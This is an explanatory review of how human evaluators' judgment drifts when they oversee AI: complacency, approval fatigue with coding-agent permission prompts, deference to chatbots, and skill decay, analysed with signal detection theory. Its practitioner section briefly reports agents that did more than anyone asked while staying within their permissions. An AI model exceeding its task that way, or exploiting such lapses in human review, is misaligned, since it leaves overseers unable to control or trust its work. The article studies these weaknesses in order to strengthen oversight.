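# Human Judgment as a Changing Standard for AI Oversight: Complacency, Cognitive Offloading and Skill Decay

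## Why AI oversight relies on human judgment, and how that judgment can change

AI oversight means checking what AI systems produce and do, and stopping or correcting them when they go wrong. People do much of this work. An evaluator is a person whose judgments of AI outputs help to train, test or approve an AI system. Most oversight methods treat the evaluator's ability as fixed, but research on automation, much of it older than modern AI, suggests that people who work beside a capable machine for months or years can lose some of their ability to do the work without it. Long experience with a machine could also improve people's judgment by teaching them to recognise its usual mistakes.

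A software engineer who used to write code might spend two years approving code that an AI model writes. An automated checker (a tool or AI model that looks for errors alongside the human evaluator) scans every change, and the engineer reads its report, looks over whatever seems risky and approves the change. Then one day the checker goes down when a change cannot wait. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) starts from a similar case, in which company policy is that experienced staff will step in. But two years of smooth approvals are evidence of how well the engineer and the checker perform together, not of the engineer's unaided performance, meaning how well a person does a task when the AI or other aid is unavailable.

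### Where human judgment enters

An evaluator's choices have their widest effect in training. In preference learning, developers train an AI on human comparisons or ratings of its outputs. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes in three steps. Developers begin with a language model that can already follow instructions. They collect human preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model, which predicts which outputs people will prefer. Then they adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers higher.

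Developers ask for comparisons because people find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that its information might be out of date, and the rater preferred that answer. The label records only the choice, not the reason for it. The rater may have known the answer, looked it up, or just liked the longer and more careful reply. A reward model learns from thousands of such choices. The standard formula depends only on the difference between two answers' scores, so it doesn't account for when the rater made the choice or what the rater had been doing over the previous year.

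People also label outputs as right or wrong, safe or unsafe, so that developers can test a model against the labels. Auditors review past decisions, or compare an AI agent's account of its work with the raw log. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, running commands and changing files. People also approve agents' actions as they happen. Anthropic built its coding agent, Claude Code, to ask users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that this causes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. In August 2026 the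 company made an automatic alternative to the prompts the default on several of its plans.

The law also relies on human judgment. The European Union's AI Act requires organisations that deploy high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training. Gan and Gan note that it does not specify how those people stay competent once AI performs the routine work. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* similarly criticises the Act for largely assuming a stable relationship between human competence and machine capability.

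### Why AI raters still depend on people

Developers already have other AI models do much of the rating because it costs less. Lambert estimates that a single human preference judgment costs around a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and an AI judgment under a cent. For some tasks no rater is needed, because a program can run the code or check the sum. Humans now do a much smaller share of the work, but the rest tends to depend on the part they still do.

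Human judgment enters AI oversight partly through the instructions. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic uses for its Claude models, a model judges answers against a list of principles that people wrote. Human judgment also enters through the reference answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) gives an unusually open account of where its own came from. Human contract reviewers supplied the labels for its contract tests as part of their jobs. For a benchmark of 54 directories of agent skills, senior engineers scored 15, and a model calibrated to their scores labelled the other 39. If those engineers had grown lax, that would have affected the labels for all 54 directories.

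Statistical methods can correct for an AI judge's bias, but only if the human labels they rely on are good. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends comparing the judge with a random sample of human labels and correcting for its errors. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that for some measures the right correction depended on which annotator had done the rating, because "the human target itself moves". That variation was between people, but a change in the same people's judgment over time would undermine the correction in the same way and be harder to notice.

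Lambert also describes hybridisation, which combines separate human and AI judgments, for example by sending hard cases to people and the rest to AI. His rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI data has little noise but more bias. This is a good reason to keep people in the process as long as their errors are unrelated and so average out. If thousands of raters use similar assistants and their judgments shift in the same direction, their errors no longer average out, and human data loses the advantage that justified its cost. Lambert expects that AI feedback will never fully replace human data, but says no study has worked out the best balance between them across broad domains.

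### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had industrial plants and flight decks in mind when she described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers, she observed, automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

Taking over from a machine requires skill, and skill fades without use. Bainbridge wrote that a once-experienced operator who has only been monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one". The machine also tends to hand back control when something unusual has gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than in normal operation. Knowledge depends on use too. People easily recall what they use often, and they come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge doubted that classroom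 teaching without practice could replace this experience.

Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments from 1950 as showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective visual watch for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. A deeper difficulty arises when a company installs a computer because it decides better than the operator, since the operator then has no clear standard for checking its decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Researchers now address a similar problem with scalable oversight (also called amplified oversight), which uses AI to help people judge outputs they could not reliably judge alone.

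Two of her remarks are relevant to early results on AI. The first people to supervise an automated plant had learned to run it by hand and still relied on those skills. Later operators could not be expected to have them, so a good record in the early years may overstate how well supervision will work later. She also noted that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because they give their operators the least practice.

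Bainbridge's five-page paper is an argument, and its evidence on manual control compares experienced operators with inexperienced ones rather than following the same people as they lose practice. Code review also differs from running a plant, because reviewers often have hours to decide when a plant operator would have seconds, and they still practise reading code every day, perhaps more than ever. Bainbridge's argument applies to abilities that automation leaves unused, such as working out from scratch how a change should be made. How much reviewers need those abilities to spot faults is an empirical question. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, think reviewers need them a great deal, and argue that overseeing agents erodes the capacities it requires. Theirs is a position paper, and the studies it cites vary in what they can show.

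### Four kinds of change

Cognitive offloading is the use of an outside aid to reduce the mental work a task requires. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defines it by the physical action involved, such as tilting one's head to read a rotated image or setting a reminder on a phone. Offloading is not bad in itself, but people decide when to do it partly by judging their own abilities, and those judgments can be mistaken, according to the summary in Neuroscience News, *Using the Outside World to Save on Brainpower*.

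Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants. Automation bias means following an automated aid's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. Both are behaviours that an observer could see in a single afternoon. Skill decay is the loss of a learned ability through lack of practice; people call it deskilling when technology has taken over the practice. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that these distinctions matter because someone can show little automation bias today and still be losing the understanding that oversight needs, and a warning label will not help that person.

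These behaviours and losses can come from changes in an evaluator's attention in the moment, willingness to make an effort, skill, or standards and values.

Attention can fail within minutes and recover after a rest. Hyrax, a software vendor, reports an Anthropic test in which people blocked roughly 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue explains only a small part of what they missed, because they were already letting through more than four in five dangerous commands before it had built up.

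People's effort depends on what they think is worthwhile, and it can return quickly if the stakes or incentives change, though habits may slow this down. Hyrax also reports that Claude Code users, who approve nearly all single prompts, reject an agent's plans 39% of the time. It infers that developers read plans carefully and click through the rest. That is plausible, but plans may also be wrong more often. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps and interrupt more often. They may have moved their effort to where it is more useful, in which case checking fewer steps would not be a sign of complacency.

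Skill changes over months. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), the broadest evidence on the rate, pools 1,344 results from 457 reports and estimates that people who stop using a skill lose half of their initial gain in accuracy after about 6.5 months, and half of their gain in speed after about 13. Those skills have a physical component and the figures assume disuse, so they transfer poorly to an engineer who reads code daily. In a task closer to evaluation, doctors found fewer growths in colonoscopies done without AI after their clinics introduced it than they had before. Practice can rebuild a skill, but it takes time, and a person who started work with the AI already in place may have no earlier skill to rebuild. Skill can also improve with experience, and a reviewer who has seen a thousand machine-made bugs may recognise the next one faster than a newcomer would.

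Changes in evaluators' standards are the hardest to detect. An engineer may come to accept long, repetitive code because the model always writes that way, and feel no loss. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took fluent style or the presence of citations as signs of accuracy, and another in which users gave favourable ratings to conversations that left their beliefs, values or actions less well aligned with reality. These studies do not establish a lasting change in professional evaluators. If such a change does happen, neither rest nor practice under the new standard will reverse it. Some changes are justified, as when someone starts rejecting a tidy-looking shortcut after learning that it fails in use.

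### Sensitivity and the decision criterion

Suppose the engineer's approval rate rises over two years. The model may have improved, or the engineer may have got worse at finding faults, or may simply demand more evidence before rejecting anything. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, pulls the last two apart. Call it a hit when the evaluator rejects a faulty output, and a false alarm when the evaluator rejects a sound one. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well the evaluator tells bad outputs from good ones:

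$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, and proportions below one half give negative numbers. An evaluator who catches 80% of errors with 5% false alarms has

$$d' = z(0.80) - z(0.05) = 0.842 - (-1.645) \approx 2.49.$$

Each output can be modelled as giving the evaluator some amount of evidence of a fault. This amount varies around 0 for sound outputs and around 2.49 for faulty ones, with a spread of 1 in both groups. The evaluator rejects any output whose evidence of a fault exceeds a cut-off, called the decision criterion, which is 1.645 in this example.

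If the engineer becomes more reluctant to reject changes and the cut-off moves to 2.33, false alarms drop from 5% to 1% and hits drop from 80% to about 56%. In a batch of 1,000 changes, 100 of them faulty, the engineer now approves about 935 instead of 875, and the number of faulty changes approved rises from 20 to about 44. Sensitivity is still 2.49, which means the engineer can tell good changes from bad ones as well as before.

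A colleague who also catches 56% of errors but still rejects 5% of sound changes has a d′ of about 1.8, a real loss of discrimination. The engineer and the colleague let through the same number of errors but need different remedies. Telling the engineer to be stricter could restore 80% detection at the old false-alarm rate, while the colleague could reach 80% only by rejecting many more sound changes. Even a weak reviewer can catch more errors by changing the criterion alone. In Gan and Gan's simulation, an organisation that has lost its checker raises detection from 21.5% to 50.6% by tolerating a false-alarm rate of 20% instead of 5%.

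To calculate d′, somebody has to know which outputs are faulty. Testers can arrange this by planting known faults, called seeded errors, in otherwise verified work. Even then, d′ does not separate attention from skill. If the engineer with a d′ of 2.49 approves half of all changes without reading them, hits fall to 40% and false alarms to 2.5%. The measured d′ drops to about 1.7, though the engineer judges the changes that do get read as well as ever. Nor does d′ separate a change of standards from a loss of skill, because an evaluator who now disagrees with the answer key about what counts as a fault will look like one who can no longer see it.

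Evaluator drift is any change over time in an evaluator's sensitivity, decision criterion or values. Which of these changes have researchers shown, over what periods, and which methods of training and checking AI do they affect?

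## Complacency and deference while working with an automated aid

The quickest of these changes involves no loss of skill. Someone working with an automated aid can start missing its errors within half an hour while still being able to find them. As the aid keeps getting things right and looking away from it has no visible consequences, they turn to other work and check the aid less often, so they aren't looking when it makes a mistake.

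### The flight-simulator experiments

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that such complacency harms performance. Forty people flew a simple flight simulation for four half-hour sessions, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the gauges for faults.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) is an earlier account of the main experiment, with 24 participants. Sixteen faults were programmed into every ten minutes. When the automation caught a fault, a red light came on and the computer fixed it. When it missed one, the light stayed green and the participant had ten seconds to notice. For some participants, the automation caught the same share of faults throughout, either 14 of the 16 or 9 of the 16. For the rest,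 it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. Everyone knew the automation was imperfect and that they had to catch what it missed, though the instructions also told them to concentrate on steering and fuel.

The groups did not differ reliably in the first ten minutes. In every later block, people with constant automation caught a smaller share of the faults that the automation missed. The group with changing automation was catching more than 80% of them after forty minutes, while the constant group's share stayed low.

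Within the constant-reliability group, people whose automation missed seven faults every ten minutes were not detectably better at catching them than people whose automation missed two. The researchers suggest that people form an early view of a system that never changes and then stop revising it. The subgroups were small, so the study could have missed a modest effect of reliability.

In a second experiment, monitoring was the only task, and people detected failures very efficiently whether or not the automation's reliability varied. This result doesn't quite fit the old vigilance studies that Bainbridge relied on, and it suggests that competition for attention matters more than boredom, at least over sessions of this length. People who use AI agents nearly always have other tasks to do while monitoring, as in the first experiment. As Mitchell and colleagues point out, they have to get their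 own work done with the agent and also judge whether each of its steps is accurate and safe.

Expertise gives little protection against complacency or automation bias. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and found both in experts as well as novices. They also concluded that instructions do not prevent automation bias. A reminder to "check the output carefully" does not reduce the other work a person has to do at the same time.

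### Losing track of the situation

A person can also be watching an automated system and still be poorly prepared to step in. Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people do a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules, and then made the system fail. People with poor situation awareness, or grasp of what was going on around them, took longer to make decisions after the failure. How much control people had kept while using the system strongly affected how much situation awareness they lost. They probably lost it because they had shifted from actively working things out to passively taking in information.

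Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. It differs from complacency because checking the system more often may not fix it, and from skill decay because the missing knowledge is about a particular flight or program. A pilot may not have time to rebuild that knowledge. A code reviewer often does, but it can take considerable effort. One developer interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) spent "quite a bit of time" working out how agent-written code fitted together in order to make a change about as small as a new font size.

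### When checking less makes sense

Checking costs time, and an aid that seldom errs does not deserve the scrutiny due to one that errs often. Suppose the aid is wrong with probability *p*, a check catches an error with probability *h*, an error that gets through costs *L*, and a check costs *c*. Checking pays when

$$p \, h \, L > c.$$

Suppose a review takes 15 minutes and catches 80% of faults, and a missed fault takes ten hours to repair. Reviewing saves time overall if more than about 3% of outputs are faulty. If 10% are faulty, each review avoids an average of 48 minutes of repair. If 1% are faulty, it avoids only about five minutes, so it is sensible for an engineer to stop reviewing every output.

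Much of the difficulty is in estimating *p*, because the engineer learns the error rate mainly by checking. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) use the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance independent evidence would justify. Smooth use leads people to rely on a system more, and severe failures may be too rare to bring that reliance back down. If one output in a thousand contains a disastrous fault, a person who inspects 500 outputs perfectly has a 61% chance of seeing no such fault. A person who has stopped inspecting will also count every unnoticed fault as a success. The paper is conceptual and does not estimate how common the gap is.

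A reviewer loses the fifteen minutes, but a customer or another team may lose the ten hours. An evaluator's task also differs from an ordinary user's. A rater who copies an AI's verdict because it is right 97% of the time will usually submit the correct label, but the developer learns nothing from that label beyond what the AI had already supplied.

This reasoning also does not explain the simulator results very well. Automation that misses seven faults in sixteen clearly needs monitoring, but the people using it monitored it poorly. The instruction to concentrate on the other tasks may partly explain this.

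Following good advice is usually the right choice, so it is hard to count a fall in independent judgment as a loss. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) makes this point and avoids the problem by using systematically unreliable advice. People who could see this advice were less willing to admit that they did not know the answer, even when they were paid for accuracy. Raters who see an AI answer may likewise use the label "can't tell" less often, which could make it harder to identify the cases that need a better-qualified person.

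### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments on how people treat a chatbot's wrong answers. They call adopting an AI's answer uncritically "cognitive surrender" and distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which people delegate part of a task but keep thinking. Participants solved seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Most had a chatbot beside the question that they were free to use. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen randomly, with a short explanation.

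In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could use the chatbot. The third experiment, with 450 people, tested whether immediate feedback and a bonus for each correct answer would together make people more careful. Its figures for working without AI come from one puzzle per person, placed at random among the seven.

| | Correct without AI | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Wrong advice followed, if consulted |
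|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 79.8% |
| Third, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 80.0% |
| Third, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 57.7% |

The finding that people followed wrong advice about 80% of the time overstates the chatbot's influence. People chose when to consult it, probably more often when they were stuck, and its wrong answer was also the one that many people reach unaided. The fairer comparison is between randomised groups, where a chatbot that gave wrong answers cut accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5%. Participants consulted it on only 53% of those puzzles. If it had no effect on the others, it cut accuracy by about 27 percentage points on the puzzles where they did consult it, which is still a large effect.

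For similar reasons, "surrender" may be too strong a word for some of these cases. Shaw and Nave count any wrong answer that a person took from the chatbot as surrender, but someone who worked through the puzzle and made the same mistake would look identical in the data. The confidence ratings are harder to explain away, because people with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77%, against 65% for those without it, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

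Without the bonus and feedback, people who consulted the chatbot rejected 20.0% of its wrong answers and 12.4% of its right ones, a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.3. With the bonus and feedback, they rejected 42.3% of wrong answers and 7.8% of right ones, a d′ of about 1.2. (The d′ values are rough, since they pool different people and puzzles.) People had become better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious, so much of the original failure came from a lack of effort.

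But the group with the bonus and feedback also solved far more puzzles without AI, and wrong advice still pulled their success rate 19 points below that level, compared with 12 points in the group without the bonus and feedback. Each person tried only one puzzle unaided, so the difference between 19 and 12 could be noise, but there is no sign that the harm shrank. Few real evaluators get feedback on every item, because a developer who already knew the right answers would have little need to ask them.

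In the second experiment, a 30-second limit lowered accuracy but did not reliably change how selectively people followed the advice. Across the experiments, people who trusted AI more were more easily misled, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less easily misled.

These were puzzles, and the participants had no professional stake in them. Ul Alam (2026), in *PAUSE*, summarises a survey of 319 knowledge workers. Those with more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking, and their work had shifted from solving problems towards verifying and combining what the AI produced. A survey cannot show whether the confidence or the reduced effort came first.

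### Approval prompts

Coding agents that ask permission before acting make users decide on many nearly identical requests, almost all of which should be approved. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, in many cases to avoid hundreds of prompts a session. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt gave the user too little information to decide. Because the paper examined only mishaps, its figures cannot show how often automatic approval leads to one.

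Even a careful person learns almost nothing from an uninformative prompt, so approving one is not really a failure of attention. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. In the terms used above, *h* is close to zero and the effort of checking is wasted. Developers have therefore tried to make these tools ask less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that Anthropic found an 84% drop in prompts when it confined Claude Code to a sandbox, a restricted area where its actions can do limited harm. The paper warns that this protects users only if someone has set the sandbox's limits correctly.

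A long record of approvals is also not reliable evidence of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make these decisions, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. Some proposed systems would learn from past approvals what to permit in future, so they would learn partly from people who had stopped reading what they approved.

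### How experienced developers supervise agents

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Most were experienced programmers, and 12 used agents every day. The developers rarely watched an agent work, and they used four shortcuts to review the result afterwards.

Some developers read the agent's plan and assumed that it had carried the plan out. Many accepted code that passed its tests, even though the agent might have written the tests too. They skimmed summaries, lists of functions or diagrams for anything that looked wrong, and they tended to trust the agent when the work was unfamiliar. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," but he lacked the knowledge to review them well. Another developer was more confident when two different agents agreed, which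 is reasonable only to the extent that the two make different mistakes.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these as necessary adaptations, not laziness, and they have a point. Developers have far more to review than they used to. Farrag (2026), in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*, cites data on more than 10,000 developers in which a 98% rise in merged code changes came with a 91% rise in review time, so reviewers as a group have not stopped checking code. Some interviewees also varied their scrutiny with the stakes. They let agents run freely on prototypes, while one who worked on part of a larger system read and approved every line.

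Much of their effort had moved to an earlier stage. They wrote standing instructions, listed actions that the agent must never take, argued with it over the plan and broke the work into small pieces that they could test separately. Working in small pieces was probably one reason they could do without watching it. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) also found that developers put more work into planning so that they would need to supervise less later. This fits the report, mentioned earlier, that experienced Claude Code users approve fewer single steps but interrupt more often.

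A good plan prevents misunderstandings, but it may not replace review, because reading the plan cannot reveal a fault that the agent introduces while carrying it out. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within their permissions and still did more than anyone had asked. None of these studies measured how many faults the developers caught, so the claim that experienced users supervise differently but as well as before is plausible but untested. Twelve of the 17 participants also worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers. The participants mostly gave agents small tasks, and skipping the middle of a longer task would leave much more of the agent's work unreviewed.

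### Which effects end when the aid goes away

In the 1992 experiment, the researchers switched the automation off for the last twenty minutes. People who had worked with constant automation began catching more faults but still caught fewer than the other group, although the two groups had started out equally good at the task by hand. They may have kept a habit of not looking, or the other group may have become better at spotting faults over the previous 100 minutes. We can't tell which, because the experiment had no third group that worked by hand throughout.

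In a companion study by Parasuraman and colleagues, people completed four half-hour cycles of ten minutes of manual work, ten minutes with one task automated, and ten more minutes of manual work. A comparison group had no automation and spent the middle ten minutes of each cycle on an unrelated task. The researchers detected no lasting harm to performance after the return to manual control. With six people in each group, however, they could have detected only a large effect, and they left open what longer periods of automation might do.

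The puzzle results are consistent with this. When Shaw and Nave took the chatbot away for one puzzle, people with no time limit, bonus or feedback got 46.9% right in the second experiment and 42.4% in the third, close to the 45.8% scored by people who had never had it. Their deference seems to have ended when the chatbot was taken away. However, a handful of puzzles is very little exposure, and some people got the unaided puzzle before they had used the chatbot much.

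An experiment that only compares people with and without an aid measures the aid's effect during use. To measure its effect after it is removed, researchers have to test people without the aid before and after the period of use, and compare them with a group that does the same work by hand in between. Paying participants for accuracy in the test afterwards helps to separate unwillingness from inability, and another test some days later shows whether the loss fades. Interviews and approval logs cannot measure this effect, because they cover people who still have the aid.

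## What short periods of AI help do to unaided performance

Several research groups have given people AI help for between ten minutes and a few weeks, taken it away, and compared them with people who never had it. Most participants were school pupils, students or people paid to take part online, and most were learning something new. The effects on unaided performance ranged from clear losses to clear gains.

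### Ten minutes of answers on request

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised trials with a total of 1,222 people. In the first, 354 people worked on fifteen fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. The AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first twelve. The researchers had given it each problem and its solution, so participants could get the right answer at once by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning for the last three problems. The comparison group had no AI for any of the fifteen. Everyone saw the correct solution after a mistake, anyone could skip a problem, and pay did not depend on accuracy.

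On the last three problems the AI group solved 57% and the comparison group 74%, a gap of 0.45 standard deviations. (Researchers call this measure Cohen's *d*. It is a different quantity from the d′ used for sensitivity.)

Part of that gap probably came from a flaw that Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but someone who was bad at fractions could pass by copying from the AI. Exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the comparison group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so the comparison group lost more of its weakest members. The second trial fixed this by testing everyone on three easy fraction problems before any help, and the gap fell to 6 points. The third trial used reading passages like those in the SAT, an American college admission test, with five assisted questions and three unaided ones.

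| | People analysed | Solved (AI group / comparison) | Skipped | Correct among those attempted | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% | 71% / 83% | −0.45 |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% | 79% / 83% | −0.20 |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% | 83% / 90% | −0.42 |

A skipped problem counts as wrong, so some of the loss came from people giving up. But the AI groups also got fewer right among the problems they attempted. In the second trial, the difference in skipping could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24).

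Liu and colleagues suggest that the AI changed people's expectations, so that once they were used to getting answers in seconds, a few minutes of arithmetic felt like more work than before. They add that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out that they could have solved it. Both ideas are plausible, but the trials did not isolate either one. The researchers did not measure expectations, or slow the AI down for some participants to see whether they persisted longer.

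A more mundane explanation is that the comparison group had more practice. They had worked through about a dozen fraction problems and seen their mistakes corrected. One of the three test problems was an exact repeat of a practice problem, which many people in the AI group had let the AI solve. Less practice would lower accuracy, and it would also make skipping more tempting because the problems would be harder. This would explain why Shaw and Nave saw no such drop when they took their chatbot away, since solving one trick puzzle does little to help people solve the next. It fits the reading trial less well, because practicing on five passages shouldn't improve anyone's reading much, though nearly all the questions followed the same pattern. Irritation at losing a useful tool may also have contributed. In the later trials the comparison group lost a sidebar too, but theirs held only general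 tips or solutions they had already seen.

### An open chatbot and a tutor in Turkish schools

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger trial, held in classrooms with nearly 1,000 pupils in grades 9 to 11 in Turkey and covering about 15% of the year's mathematics. After a teacher's lesson, the pupils did practice problems and then sat an exam without notes or AI. One group practised with only the textbook and their notes. Another also had an open chatbot built on GPT-4. A third had the same model with instructions, written with teachers' input, to give hints but not the answer.

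Pupils with the open chatbot scored 48% higher than the comparison group in practice and 17% lower on the exam. Pupils with the tutor scored 127% higher than the comparison group in practice and about the same on the exam, so the tutor avoided the drop in exam scores but produced no measurable gain.

Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils used the open chatbot as a "crutch". The chatbot also made mistakes, and PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that pupils copied the flawed answers without understanding them. Some pupils may therefore have learned wrong methods as well as missing practice. Current models make far fewer errors in school mathematics, so the harm from wrong answers has probably shrunk since the 2023–24 school year, but pupils have at least as much reason to copy from a more accurate model.

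Few trials test people long after they have had AI help. Fan (2026) reports in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that Barcaui (2025) gave 120 students a surprise test 45 days later. Those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored eleven percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way. Records from ordinary use suggest a similar effect. Rismanchian and colleagues (2026), whom Fan also cites, analysed 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on problems that an AI could do for them, and their scores fell on supervised tests but rose on unsupervised ones. Other things changed over those years too, but the opposite changes in scores would be hard to explain without AI.

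### Skills that never form

Working programmers are more like the people who evaluate AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 of them, nearly all with at least four years' experience. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio, a Python library none had used. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write all the code. Straight afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding errors in it.

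The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (*d* = 0.738). Shen and Tamkin describe this as a 17% reduction, and Anthropic, where they did the work, gives averages of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the group without AI. However, 4.15 points out of 27 is nearer 15 percentage points. The AI group was not reliably faster, although everyone in it finished both tasks and four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

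A likely reason for the difference in scores is that programmers without AI ran into more errors, a median of three compared with one for those with AI. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding how Trio runs several jobs at once, which the quiz covered. The gap in scores was widest on the debugging questions, which test what a code reviewer most needs, and narrowest on reading code. This breakdown was exploratory and relies on a handful of answers per person, since the whole quiz had only 14 questions.

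From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin sorted the people in the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
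| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People who asked for explanations did about as well as those who worked without AI. But participants chose how to use the AI, and good programmers may be more inclined to ask about concepts. In the slowest group, being lost may have led people to keep asking for fixes, rather than the reverse. The group with the highest average had only two people.

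The AI group in this experiment finished the hour knowing less about Trio than they might have, though nobody lost an existing skill. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) argue in *Process-Constituted Intelligence* that people develop abilities by attempting, failing and revising, so an assistant that does those things for a learner can stop the ability from forming, however good the finished work looks. Fan treats expertise as belonging to a person in a particular domain, so even an experienced professional becomes a learner again with an unfamiliar library. A reviewer whose AI writes code in a language the reviewer does not know may learn much less of it than the hours spent with the code would suggest.

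How often this happens in real work is unknown, and much of the evidence comes from these 52 people. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), an observational paper on elite skill formation, finds a real difference in practice style between cohorts of users. Its tests do not establish that AI caused the difference, and it relies on Shen and Tamkin's trial for evidence that AI use during learning lowers later unaided performance.

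### The essay-writing EEG study

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) drew far more public attention than any of these studies but supports much weaker conclusions. In three sessions over four months, 54 people, mostly college students, wrote short essays while wearing electroencephalography (EEG) caps, which record small voltage changes from brain activity. Eighteen used GPT-4o, eighteen used a search engine and eighteen used no tools. Eighteen of the 54 returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used AI wrote without it and those who had used no tools were given AI.

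Kosmyna and colleagues reported that AI users had the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and were worst at quoting from them. These differences did not fully disappear when AI users later wrote without AI. The researchers called this effect "cognitive debt".

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, praise the effort but dispute much of the interpretation. They calculate that a study of this design needed about 159 people. The EEG analysis involved up to 1,000 statistical tests, and the original researchers did not clearly explain how they corrected for running so many. In that analysis, a "significant connection" meant one that was stronger in one group than in another, so a group with fewer of them was not necessarily using its brain less. The original paper's results and discussion are also inconsistent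 about which of the switched groups quoted its essays more accurately. People who used the search engine quoted their essays about as well as people with no tools, which doesn't fit well with the idea that handing work to a tool creates a debt.

Poor recall is also to be expected from people who did not write all of their own sentences. The fourth session is the relevant test of unaided ability, but it had no comparison group that wrote a fourth essay alone after writing three alone. The study therefore does not show whether using AI made anyone a worse writer.

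### Whether people notice

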